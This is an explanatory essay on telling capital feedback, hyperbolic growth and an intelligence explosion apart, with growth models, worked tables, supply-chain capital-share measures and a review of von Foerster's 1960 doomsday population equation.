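# How to tell apart capital feedback, hyperbolic growth and an intelligence explosion

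## What are the three accounts, and what would tell them apart?

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the total value of what an economy produces. In the richest countries it has been remarkably steady. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of how economists model very capable AI, starts from two regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out in 1957: over the long run, output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and workers receive a roughly constant fraction of total output. Both have held up well since. Over a longer stretch of history, though, steady growth is the exception, because the world economy began growing faster with the Industrial Revolution. Several groups of writers think growth could speed up again, and this time keep speeding up.

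All three accounts describe positive feedback, in which something the economy produces goes back in as an input, so that more of it today yields still more tomorrow. They differ in what goes back in. In the capital-feedback account, it is capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. In the hyperbolic-growth account, it is output itself, through the people it supports and the ideas they have. In the intelligence-explosion account, it is AI that does AI research. Each account has to explain current events better than an ordinary technology boom does, meaning heavy investment in a useful technology with no lasting rise in the growth rate.

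### The three loops

Everyone agrees that an economy that spends part of its output on machines can produce more next year and use part of that to buy more machines. The capital-feedback account adds that this loop can run with hardly any people. Its philosophical version comes from Nick Land, the best-known writer of accelerationism, which holds that capitalism's disruptive tendencies should be pushed further instead of resisted. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (Land, 2017) describes commerce and industry driving each other in a runaway process that "grows in order to grow". The economists' version concerns robots that build robots. The bottleneck is human labor, since a tenth excavator adds little on a site with one driver, and investment does not produce drivers. For Trammell and Korinek, the central question is therefore whether AI will let capital replace labor closely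 enough to drive growth on its own.

The hyperbolic-growth account began as an explanation of the distant past. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output. The economist Michael Kremer tested this in 1993 on about a million years of population history. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) reports his finding that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population at the time. A quantity that grows this way follows a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. People are the bottleneck here too, but for a different reason. The loop works only while extra output leads to extra people, and in the twentieth century population growth slowed in countries that were getting richer. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that AI could restore the loop, since investment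 can multiply AI workers in a way it cannot multiply human ones.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a capable enough machine could go to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the twentieth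 century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Good's argument does depend on its last step, which does not follow from the premises. They imply that a machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how quickly. Suppose a machine of quality 100 designs one of quality 150, which designs one of 175, which designs one of 187.5, with each gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better successor, as Good requires, but none ever reaches 200. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something that better AI does not supply. This could be human judgment, data or, above all, computing power for training and experiments. The premise that AI helps to improve AI already holds, but it is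 too weak to imply an explosion, which depends on how much AI helps.

### Output, capital, labor and technology

Most of the economics here involves output (Y), capital (K), labor (L) and technology (A), which means how much output an economy gets from a given amount of capital and labor. Economists can't observe A directly, so they infer it from total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that increases in capital and labor do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours of work by 1%, and that owners of capital receive a third of income and workers two thirds. Weighted by those shares, capital explains 1 percentage point of the growth and labor about 0.7, leaving about 1.3 points as TFP. TFP also includes any measurement errors, so a jump over a year or two is weak evidence of a jump in technology.

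The letter A also changes meaning from one literature to another. Erdil and Besiroglu use it for the productivity of the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues use it for the efficiency of AI software, which they define by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Ord uses it for the cognitive capability of an AI system. The A of an AI laboratory can therefore grow explosively while the A of the economy around it grows slowly, and switching between the two meanings causes much confusion. Here, A means economy-wide technology, and "software efficiency" means the AI quantity.

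The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of capital. How these shares change as machines accumulate depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using more machines per worker. If they use 5% more, the elasticity is about 0.5, and the labor share goes up because relative wages rose by more than the number of machines per worker. If they use 20% more, the elasticity is about 2, and the labor share goes down. The dividing line is an elasticity of one. Economists call the inputs gross complements below it and gross substitutes above it.

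Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as putting the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at or below one today. In that range, adding many machines makes labor the scarce input, and growth is then limited by how fast technology makes each worker more productive, which in rich countries has been about 2% a year. Above one, capital accumulation alone can sustain growth, and labor's share of income heads toward zero. Wages could still rise, since a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total may be a larger amount than before.

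Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, to experiment with better ways of training them, and to run finished models (inference). It comes from chips, which are machines that firms buy with the proceeds of earlier output. So a warehouse full of chips counts as capital in one account and as a research input in another.

### Steady, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

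A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so it always takes the same time to double. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit before a fixed date. In the illustration below, every column begins with a doubling that takes 20 years, or about 3.5% growth a year.

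| | Exponential | Superexponential without a final date | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Second | 20 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Third | 20 years | 6.7 years | 5 years |
| Fourth | 20 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Fifth | 20 years | 4 years | 1.25 years |
| Twenty doublings in all | 400 years | about 72 years | just under 40 years |
| Output becomes infinite | never | never | after 40 years |

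In the middle column, the nth doubling takes 20 years divided by n, so the total time grows without limit, though slowly. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the total never exceeds 40 years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used this arithmetic in a 1985 toy model of an intelligence explosion, which Ord retells. In the model, digital researchers take over the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of computer speed also doubles the researchers' speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years.

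Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity at a finite date. A hyperbola may describe growth well for a while, until something outside the equation limits it. One likely limit is the time it takes to go once around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. Designing and training a new AI model takes months, and some minimum will remain however clever the designers become. Because each round takes at least that minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Growth can still be very fast, but it doesn't reach infinity at a finite date. If each round improves the system by the same proportion, growth settles into a new and faster exponential.

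In the second row of the table, after two doublings, the superexponential and hyperbolic columns are identical, so data from that stage can't tell them apart. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. It looks as if the measure will become infinite at a finite date, but it never would if the pattern continued. More generally, no finite run of data can show that a curve will reach infinity in a finite time.

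Another weakness of capability measures is that the type of growth can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. World output is measured in inflation-adjusted money, a unit that wasn't chosen to make growth look like a straight line. AI capability has no such unit, so anyone who claims it is "accelerating" needs to specify the scale.

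### What makes a signature useful

A signature is a pattern that is more likely under one account than under its rivals. Statisticians measure its strength with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of seeing the pattern if the account is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is true. You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good* credits Good with developing both the Bayes factor and the "weight of evidence", a measure of how far an observation should shift a belief.

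How far an observation should shift someone's view depends on how much more likely it is under one account than the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intelligence explosion in its early stages would have a 90% chance of bringing a surge of data-center construction, and an ordinary technology boom would have an 80% chance. Someone who starts at even odds and sees the surge should raise their probability of an explosion only to 53%. If they instead see a pattern that has a 50% chance of appearing under the explosion and a 5% chance under the boom, they should go from 50% to 91%. If they don't see that pattern, they should drop only to 34%. The absence of a strong signature counts against an account, but often much less than its presence would have counted in favor.

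Faster growth of world output is poor evidence for choosing among the three accounts, because all three predict it. A large and lasting rise could still help distinguish them from an ordinary boom. Record investment, soaring share prices and rapidly improving products could not, because an ordinary boom has all of them. Combining weak signs doesn't make them strong evidence either, because they can share a cause. Chip sales, data center construction, electricity demand and memory prices all rise when a few large companies decide to spend more on AI, so they are not four independent confirmations.

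### Why an ordinary boom is hard to rule out

Evidence of feedback does not rule out an ordinary boom, because ordinary growth involves feedback too. Engineers have long used machine tools to make better machine tools and computers to design better computers, while rich economies kept growing at about their old pace. Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably exhibit some kind of feedback. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a feedback loop in AI research may speed up some development cycles and still run into limits on energy, hardware, experiments or human decisions, so the loop's existence does not determine the path growth will take.

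A boom can also raise the growth rate for years without changing it permanently. If AI makes an economy 10% more productive, and firms take ten years to put it to use, annual growth runs about one percentage point higher for that decade and then drops back. Output stays higher than it would have been, but it grows at the old rate. The same thing could happen on a far larger scale. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year. One of their routes to it is a burst of rapid automation, and they note that the surge might be temporary. So even a year or two of unprecedented growth would leave open whether a feedback loop had closed.

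The counterpart inside AI research is what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that process by a factor of a thousand, the total falls to just over half of what it was and stays there until somebody improves the other process. During the spurt, progress may accelerate with no extra people or chips, and an observer could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

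*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models how the spread of an innovation through networks can lead to chaotic cycles of boom and bust. The upswing of such a cycle must include a period of rising growth rates. A crash in AI investment would fit this model, but it would not rule out the runaway accounts, since a feedback loop can stall for lack of money and start again later.

### Where the accounts overlap

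In places, the three accounts describe the same process in different vocabularies. Land's "Teleoplexy", an essay in Mackay and Avanessian's accelerationist anthology *#ACCELERATE#*, describes capital flowing into automation, self-replication and self-improvement until it escapes into an intelligence explosion. In that essay, capital feedback comes first and leads to Good's machine. Land (2014) goes further in *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, presenting the identity in the title as the one question behind two decades of work. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from the intelligence explosion and frames it as a matter of growth rates on "cognitive reinvestment", which applies the language of capital accumulation to intelligence instead of money.

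A hyperbola that fits the data does not show which feedback loop produced it, because any quantity whose growth rate rises in proportion to its level follows a hyperbola, whether it is capital, world output or the capability of AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu derive hyperbolic growth from a standard economic model once AI can do the work of people, because investment can then increase every input, and larger inputs raise output more than proportionally. The loop in that model runs through capital, ideas and AI at once.

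Tracing how money is spent doesn't always distinguish the accounts either. When an AI company sells a better model, spends the revenue on chips and uses the chips to train the next model, the same loop involves both capital feedback and AI improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates in individual firms, even where its effect on the whole economy is small.

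The remaining dispute is over which loop closes first, what limits it, and who directs it. The order matters because it determines where acceleration should show up. In Trammell and Korinek's models, machines that can replace labor in production are enough to raise growth dramatically and push the labor share down, while automating research alone may do neither. If technology stands still, self-replicating capital grows at a fast but constant rate. An intelligence explosion could instead begin with software efficiency accelerating inside a few companies while output, wages and factories change little. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly allow for this case, since AI might become superb at improving algorithms but remain mediocre at most other paid work. The evidence would favor capital feedback if the labor share fell across many industries before AI research sped up, and an intelligence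 explosion if the research sped up first.

Each loop can continue only under certain conditions. The capital loop needs machines that can do without workers, the historical output loop needed population to keep pace, and the AI research loop needs further improvements to remain within reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that gains from better software must eventually level off, but puts the limit very high, based on a rough estimate that language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. That argument concerns how far software could improve and leaves open how quickly it could do so.

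The accounts differ most on whether humans can direct the process, and this is the question growth statistics help least to answer. Good wrote in 1959 that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. This assumes that someone can give them an aim. Land thinks no one can, because he sees humanity as only the temporary host of a process whose sole purpose is its own growth. The equations of hyperbolic growth include output, people and ideas but not what anyone wants, so a world economy could follow exactly the same curve whether or not humans still directed it.

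## Can capital multiply without human labor, and could we measure it?

Nick Land's and the economists' versions of the capital-feedback account both need something countable that would show whether machines are multiplying without human labor.

### Land's process and his doubts about measuring it

In *Teleoplexy* (2014), an essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology, Land defines acceleration as the time structure of capital accumulation. He builds on the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who saw investment as a detour. Someone who spends a day knotting a net instead of fishing by hand goes hungry that night but catches more fish every day afterward. Making the net is both saving and improving technology, so Land treats commerce and technology as a single process. The bigger catch also frees up time to make more nets. Land regards acceleration as normal for any process whose output feeds back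 into it in this way.

People normally build ovens because they want bread. Critics of modern industry have long complained that it reverses this, making the production of ovens, and of machines that make ovens, the goal. Land accepts this description but does not share their regret, and he coins the word "teleoplexy" for purpose twisted in this way. Whether people have lost control of the process is a separate question from whether the machines can multiply without them.

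Land treats teleoplexy as a magnitude, like speed or temperature, and thinks accelerationism must eventually measure it "or disintegrate trying". He gives three reasons why this will be difficult.

Prices, the obvious data to use, reflect how scarce a good is relative to everything else, so they can fall while its quantity grows. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, while the share of the economy that pays for computing has shrunk, a finding he credits to the economist Chad Jones. Anyone who measured computing by its share of spending would have concluded that it was declining.

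Asset values have a different problem, because they include forecasts. If investors decide that a robot company will dominate manufacturing, its share price may double before it builds any more robots. Land uses the term "virtuality" for the way things that don't exist yet already influence where money goes.

The last obstacle is that market prices affect what they are supposed to measure. When traders bid up a robot maker's shares, the company can raise money more cheaply and build more robots, which may then justify the higher price. Land thinks the process already measures itself through computerized financial markets, which would leave outside observers with no independent measure.

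*Teleoplexy* also warns that familiar institutions may hide the trend. Land expects corporations, digital networks, cities and states to change the path of growth as well as conceal it. The law may keep treating people as the owners of capital that in practice runs itself. He also expects official statistics to miss productive equipment that households buy, since a 3D printer in a garage counts as a consumer purchase even if its owner makes machine parts with it.

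Land allows for a negative result. He wants accelerationists to track the process whether the evidence confirms or disconfirms it, and says that a fully worked-out negative answer would yield an adequate ecological theory of the Anthropocene, the period in which humans dominate the planet. But he names no quantity, threshold or date, and someone could use the masks to explain away almost any negative result, for example by claiming that the capital is hidden in garages if factories fail to multiply. A fair test would fix the quantity in advance and treat each mask as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Hidden household factories would use electricity and raw materials, and a secret government program would have to buy chips from somebody. If heavy investment continued for decades, machines still needed as much human labor as before, and nobody could find the missing capital, it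 would be reasonable to conclude that Land was wrong.

### Why machines normally stop multiplying

Extra machines add little when workers are scarce. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives the example of a third hammer, which is less useful than the first two because people have only two hands. Each new machine adds less output than the one before, but it still wears out as much and eventually needs replacing.

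Suppose a country invests 30% of its output and 5% of its machines wear out each year. While machines are scarce, the investment more than covers the wear, and the stock grows. But output grows more slowly than the stock, so investment shrinks relative to the stock. Once the machines are worth six years of output, replacing the 5% that wear out takes 30% of a year's output. That uses up all the investment, and growth stops. Better technology or more workers can restart it, but investing a larger share of output only raises the level at which it stops.

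Trammell and Patel offer two reasons to think that rich economies still work like this. First, if machines could already multiply without more workers, each improvement in technology could permanently raise the growth rate, and centuries of improvements should have produced rapid acceleration instead of steady growth. Second, inventors mostly try to save labor, which suggests that labor is the scarce input. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient, so inventors would have more reason to improve the robots.

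Scarce labor explains both why growth has been steady and why firms put so much effort into saving labor. Land could answer that growth has been steady because governments held it down, and he does predict that managing a "controlled explosion" will be the typical practical problem of modern civilization. But government restraint would not explain why firms try so hard to save labor.

### When output depends on machines alone

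Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. The third hammer comes with its own pair of hands, and doubling the machines doubles the output. Economists write this as

Y = AK

where Y and K are output and capital as before, and A is now the output that each unit of capital yields in a year. Trammell and Korinek give A a concrete meaning: it is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

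If people invest a fraction s of output, they add sY, or sAK, to the stock of capital each year. If a fraction d of the stock wears out, they lose dK. The stock therefore changes by

sAK − dK = (sA − d)K

and dividing by K gives a growth rate of sA − d. The size of the stock has dropped out of the formula, so the millionth machine adds as much as the first, and accumulation never slows down. Output grows at the same rate as capital, because it is always A times as large.

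The table keeps the earlier figures, with s at 0.3 and d at 0.05, and lets growth compound continuously.

| Machines each machine can build in a year (A) | Growth rate (sA − d) | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0% | never |
| 0.5 | 10% a year | 6.9 years |
| 1 | 25% a year | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 55% a year | 1.3 years |

The top row shows that full automation does not guarantee growth. Machines that copy themselves too slowly only replace what wears out. Above that level, growth is very sensitive to A. Doubling A from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the growth rate by 2.5, because wear and tear stays the same. Growth also depends on saving. If people invested only 10% of output, an economy with A at 0.5 would not grow.

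As long as A stays constant, growth is exponential. It is very fast by historical standards but does not accelerate after the initial jump. Growth becomes superexponential when engineers make the machines better at building machines. If they doubled A every ten years, starting from 0.5, growth would rise from 10% a year to 25% after a decade and 55% after two. Trammell and Korinek expect A to rise because once labor stops being the bottleneck, improving the machines becomes the most profitable kind of research. They also show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving could not fall fast enough to cancel the acceleration.

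If A improves steadily, the growth rate climbs without limit but stays finite at every date, so output does not follow a hyperbola. Output would head toward infinity at a fixed date only if A rose faster as output rose, for instance because some of the new machines did research. The hyperbolic-growth account relies on this link from output to ideas.

Machines could also multiply in one part of the economy while the rest still needs people. In one of Trammell and Korinek's variants, robots build robots without human labor, but making consumer goods takes both machines and workers. If machines earn a third of the income in the consumer sector, and the stock of machines grows by 25% a year, consumption grows by only about 8% a year. Under one assumption about how machines and workers combine, labor's share of income in that sector stays constant. Trammell and Korinek treat this as an edge case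 and set it aside, but it is a good reason to look at the industries that make machines separately, since national totals might not show that machines there were multiplying without human labor.

### When one input can't be copied

Machines may be able to make more machines, but they can't make more natural resources. Trammell and Korinek therefore add an input in fixed supply, which they call "land", to represent all natural resources. They assume it receives a constant 5% of income, which is on the high side, since they put the actual share below 5% and see no appreciable rise in it.

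Once machines replace workers, output is then proportional to technology times capital to the power 0.95. Diminishing returns are back, in a very weak form. A 1% rise in capital raises output by 0.95%, so accumulation alone must eventually run down. If technology improves steadily, the economy settles at a growth rate g where capital and output grow together, which means that

g = (growth of technology) + 0.95g

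and so g is 20 times the growth of technology. An improvement of 1% a year, which supports growth of about 1.5% when capital receives a third of income, would support 20%. But growth is now exponential. The same steady improvement that caused acceleration in the model without land only keeps growth constant here.

In its early decades, an economy with a weak resource limit would look almost exactly like one with no limit. With no further improvement in technology, each doubling of capital lowers output per machine by about 3.4%. Growth that again starts at 25% would fall to 16% after ten doublings, when the capital stock is a thousand times larger, and to 10% after twenty, when it is a million times larger.

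The weak point of this argument is the assumption that resources receive 5% of income. If they received 10%, technology growth of 1% a year would support 10% growth instead of 20%, and at 25% it would support only 4%. Today's figure also comes from an economy in which labor was usually the scarce input. If machines multiplied and found no good substitutes for some mineral or energy source, its price would rise and its owners would take a growing share of income. If substitution were hard enough, that share would approach 100% and growth would stall. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is far off, partly because human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface. A rising resource share during a surge of machine building would suggest that the limit was closer than they think.

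### How fast could today's factories copy themselves?

The formula needs a value for A, but a single number can't capture an economy in which steelworks need electricity and power stations need steel. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series by a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates the growth rate from input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. Binder divides the US economy into 398 sectors, adds the equipment each one needs and how fast it wears out, and replaces the workers with robots and computers. The result is the fastest rate at which all the sectors could grow together if people reinvested everything, which economists call the Von Neumann growth rate.

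Such a rate partly avoids Land's problem with prices. If steel became twice as expensive relative to concrete, many entries in the tables would change, but the maximum growth rate would not, provided factories still needed the same physical amounts of each. When the economy grows at this maximum rate, the output of every good grows equally fast, so the overall growth rate doesn't depend on how an economist weights the goods.

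The figures below assume that plants run around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. Each row adds to the ones above it.

| What Binder's calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots at $30,000 each, plus their computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
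| Delays in building and installing | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Related work reaches a similar estimate. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that fully automated robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates doubling times of four to eight months if factories can use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and production methods from earlier decades.

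Binder's summary, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), headlines an economy that doubles roughly every year, but this requires people to reinvest almost everything. Growth is roughly proportional to the share of output reinvested after replacing worn-out machines. The bottom row of the table implies that people reinvest a little over half. If they reinvested 30%, the growth rate of 0.59 would fall to about 0.18, and the economy would take nearly four years to double. Binder replies that countries and firms competing for power might save far more than they do today, because a country that consumed half its output would quickly fall behind one that consumed nothing. That is possible, but it is a political prediction, which input-output tables can't support.

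Chips may be another weak point. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that production of the most advanced semiconductors might be the main bottleneck, since it is very complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips make up only a small fraction of the capital such an economy needs, so it could compensate for the delays by building a larger chip industry. However, an industry's small share of cost does not prove that it can expand quickly. The reader suggested that the bottleneck might appear at the fourth doubling if not at the first, and Binder conceded that a broad sector in the tables could hide such a bottleneck.

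All of these estimates assume full automation, so they are not evidence for the disputed claim that machines can do all the work or soon will. They do show that if machines could, physical production would not limit growth to a few percent a year.

The calculation shows how the mix of output would change if capital were reproducing itself. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%. Metal production's share grows about elevenfold. Data centers make up only half a percent. So a surge in data center spending, without a similar surge in spending on machine tools, metals and the factories that make them, looks more like an economy buying a lot of one product than like capital reproducing itself.

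### Following each dollar down the supply chain

A more direct test is to track who gets paid. For example, a factory with no workers might sell a robot for $100. Its owners keep $40 and spend $60 on parts. The parts maker pays $20 in wages, keeps $10 and spends $30 on materials. The materials supplier pays $20 in wages and keeps $10. All the income at the robot factory goes to capital, but across the whole supply chain, workers receive $40 and owners of capital receive $60.

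That 60% is the robot's network-adjusted capital share, the fraction of spending on a good that goes to capital across its whole supply chain. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) treats a share of 100% as a full self-replication loop. The chain has to include the makers of the equipment. As Trammell told Patel, in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated, because people still do much of the work of making the machines that automate the final step.

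The current readings show no movement toward closing the loop. Trammell puts the network-adjusted capital share of US computer and electronic products at around 50% and describes it as very stable. As of July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds the share for electronics flat or slightly falling. It also tracks the highest share in any sector, since the loop could close first in an unexpected industry. That maximum is also flat, and below a peak from earlier in the century. The Lab classes both readings as neutral, meaning they lie in the middle part of the range it would expect from each series' behavior up to 2019. The Lab's ten other indicators are more mixed. Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) finds no decisive evidence overall that capital accumulation has begun to drive growth on its own.

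When capital's share of payments is 50%, even very large cuts in labor leave it short of 100%. Suppose automation removes nine tenths of the labor in the electronics supply chain while payments to capital stay the same. For every $50 paid to capital, payments to workers fall from $50 to $5, and capital's share rises to 91%. Removing nine tenths of the remaining labor raises it only to 99%. The Lab therefore transforms the share into a measure that rises with the logarithm of the ratio of capital payments to labor payments, so that each tenfold cut in labor raises the measure by the same amount.

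Even if machines did 99% of the work, that might not be enough for robots to keep multiplying. If building a robot takes 100 hours of human work across the whole supply chain, and people can supply 2 billion hours a year, they can build at most 20 million robots a year. If the work falls to 10 hours per robot, the limit rises to 200 million. Production can surge until it reaches the new limit and then stop growing, as it would in a temporary boom. For growth to continue, the hours needed for each robot must keep falling at least as fast as production grows, or reach zero.

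The measure can also rise without any new automation, because payments to capital include profits that a company earns when customers have no other supplier. If the robot in the example became scarce and its price rose to $200, with the same workers on the same wages, the network-adjusted capital share would rise from 60% to 80%. Industries that own a scarce resource can have a high share for a similar reason, whether or not they can produce more of it. A rise in the maximum would therefore be much stronger evidence of automation if it occurred in machine tools than in an industry that earns mainly rents.

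Electronics is especially exposed to these problems because demand for AI chips has been so strong. Its official data are also incomplete. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) finds that official statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, and so have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points. The research group says the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them, which official accounts handle badly. If much of the missing income is profit, the capital share in electronics may be higher than the published figures suggest. But high profits on scarce chips would not show that the chips' supply chain needs fewer people. Land was right that official statistics can miss large amounts of income from capital, though in this case an accounting convention hid the income and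 economists were able to find it.

### What robot factories and chip plants would have to show

Profits can distort the network-adjusted capital share, so hours of work are a useful check on it. If the share for industrial robots rose steadily for several years while the total hours of human work behind each robot fell at a similar pace, high profits could not explain the change. The total would have to include the hours spent making the gearboxes, sensors and steel, working in the mines and on the power lines, and repairing the robots. A factory with no workers on the floor is weak evidence that robots need less human work, since the work may have moved to a supplier.

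Growth in the number of robots also doesn't show that they are self-replicating. *The Industrial Explosion* reports that the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, or about 12% growth a year. People designed, built and installed those robots, and could shorten the doubling time a great deal by hiring more workers and opening more plants, without any feedback loop. Self-replication would require the number of robots to keep growing quickly while the human workforce behind them stayed level or shrank. A large share of the new robots would also have to go into making robots, machine tools and the materials for both.

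Chip plants need a stricter test than robot factories, because few people work on their production floors even now. Most of the labor comes from construction crews, the engineers who build the manufacturing equipment, chemical suppliers and chip designers. AI might soon take over much of the design work, which would raise the capital share. But the AI running on these chips would need to control robots to pour the foundations of the next plant and assemble its machines, so chip plants could become self-replicating only together with robots.

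Rental prices could give an earlier hint than either test. Under ordinary diminishing returns, a growing supply of chips should reduce what each chip earns. Yet Patel pointed out in 2026 that an H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years before, although the world had far more computing power and better chips. Capital feedback would have this effect, but so would a shortage of new chips in an ordinary boom. If the shortage was the cause, rents should fall once manufacturers catch up with demand. If rents stay high through several further doublings of the supply, diminishing returns would no longer apply to chips, though people might still be doing much of the work of building them.

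## Has world output ever grown hyperbolically, and does it still?

The best-known hyperbola in the study of growth describes people instead of output, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is population and t is the year. The number in brackets shrinks every year, so the population grows, and at 2026.87 (13 November 2026) the formula divides by zero. The formula typically differed from the estimates by only about 7%. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

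Biologists usually assumed that a growing population slows its own growth, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues thought humans might be an exception. Because humans communicate, they argued, a larger population could cooperate better against nature and so grow faster.

The table compares their formula with what happened. The actual figures for 1960 to 1980 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and those for 2026 from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). Growth rates in the first three rows are averages over the following ten years.

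| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| July 2026 | about 475 billion | 8.3 billion | about 265% | 0.8% |

The population growth rate fell below the hyperbolic curve in the 1970s, but population itself took about 20 years longer to do so because it had run ahead of the curve in the 1960s. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. Anyone who checked only population size would have thought the forecast was sound long after growth had slowed.

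Population would have fallen behind the curve even if families had stayed large. Suppose every woman had eight children who all survived, and a generation took 28 years. The population would quadruple every 28 years, or grow by about 5% a year. The formula required faster growth than that from about 2007 on.

Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature, and calculated that this meant roughly halving the birth rate. They did not expect the population to become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act before the planet's limits forced them to.

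### Why a hyperbola reaches infinity

The same curve can describe output. Suppose output Y grows according to

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where dY/dt is the amount that output gains per year, and a and b are positive constants. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. The constant b therefore measures how strongly growth depends on size. If b is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate. If b is 0.5, doubling output raises the growth rate by about 41%. With b at zero, size would make no difference, and growth would be exponential.

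The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow Y^(−b), which gets smaller as output grows. Its rate of change is −bY^(−b−1) times dY/dt, which comes to −ab. That is a constant, so Y^(−b) falls in a straight line and must hit zero at some date T. At that date Y is infinite. Before then,

Y^(−b) = ab(T − t)

and since the growth rate is aY^b,

growth rate = 1/(b(T − t))

The constant a has dropped out. Anyone who knows b and the current growth rate can work out how many years remain.

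The time left is proportional to Y^(−b), so each doubling of output multiplies it by 2^(−b). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before, or half as long if b is 1.

If b is 0.5 and the economy is growing by 4% a year, the time left is 1/(0.5 × 0.04), or 50 years, and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last.

| Years from now | Output (today = 1) | Growth rate | Years left |
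|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4% | 50 |
| 14.6 | 2 | 5.7% | 35.4 |
| 25 | 4 | 8% | 25 |
| 32.3 | 8 | 11.3% | 17.7 |
| 37.5 | 16 | 16% | 12.5 |
| 43.75 | 64 | 32% | 6.25 |

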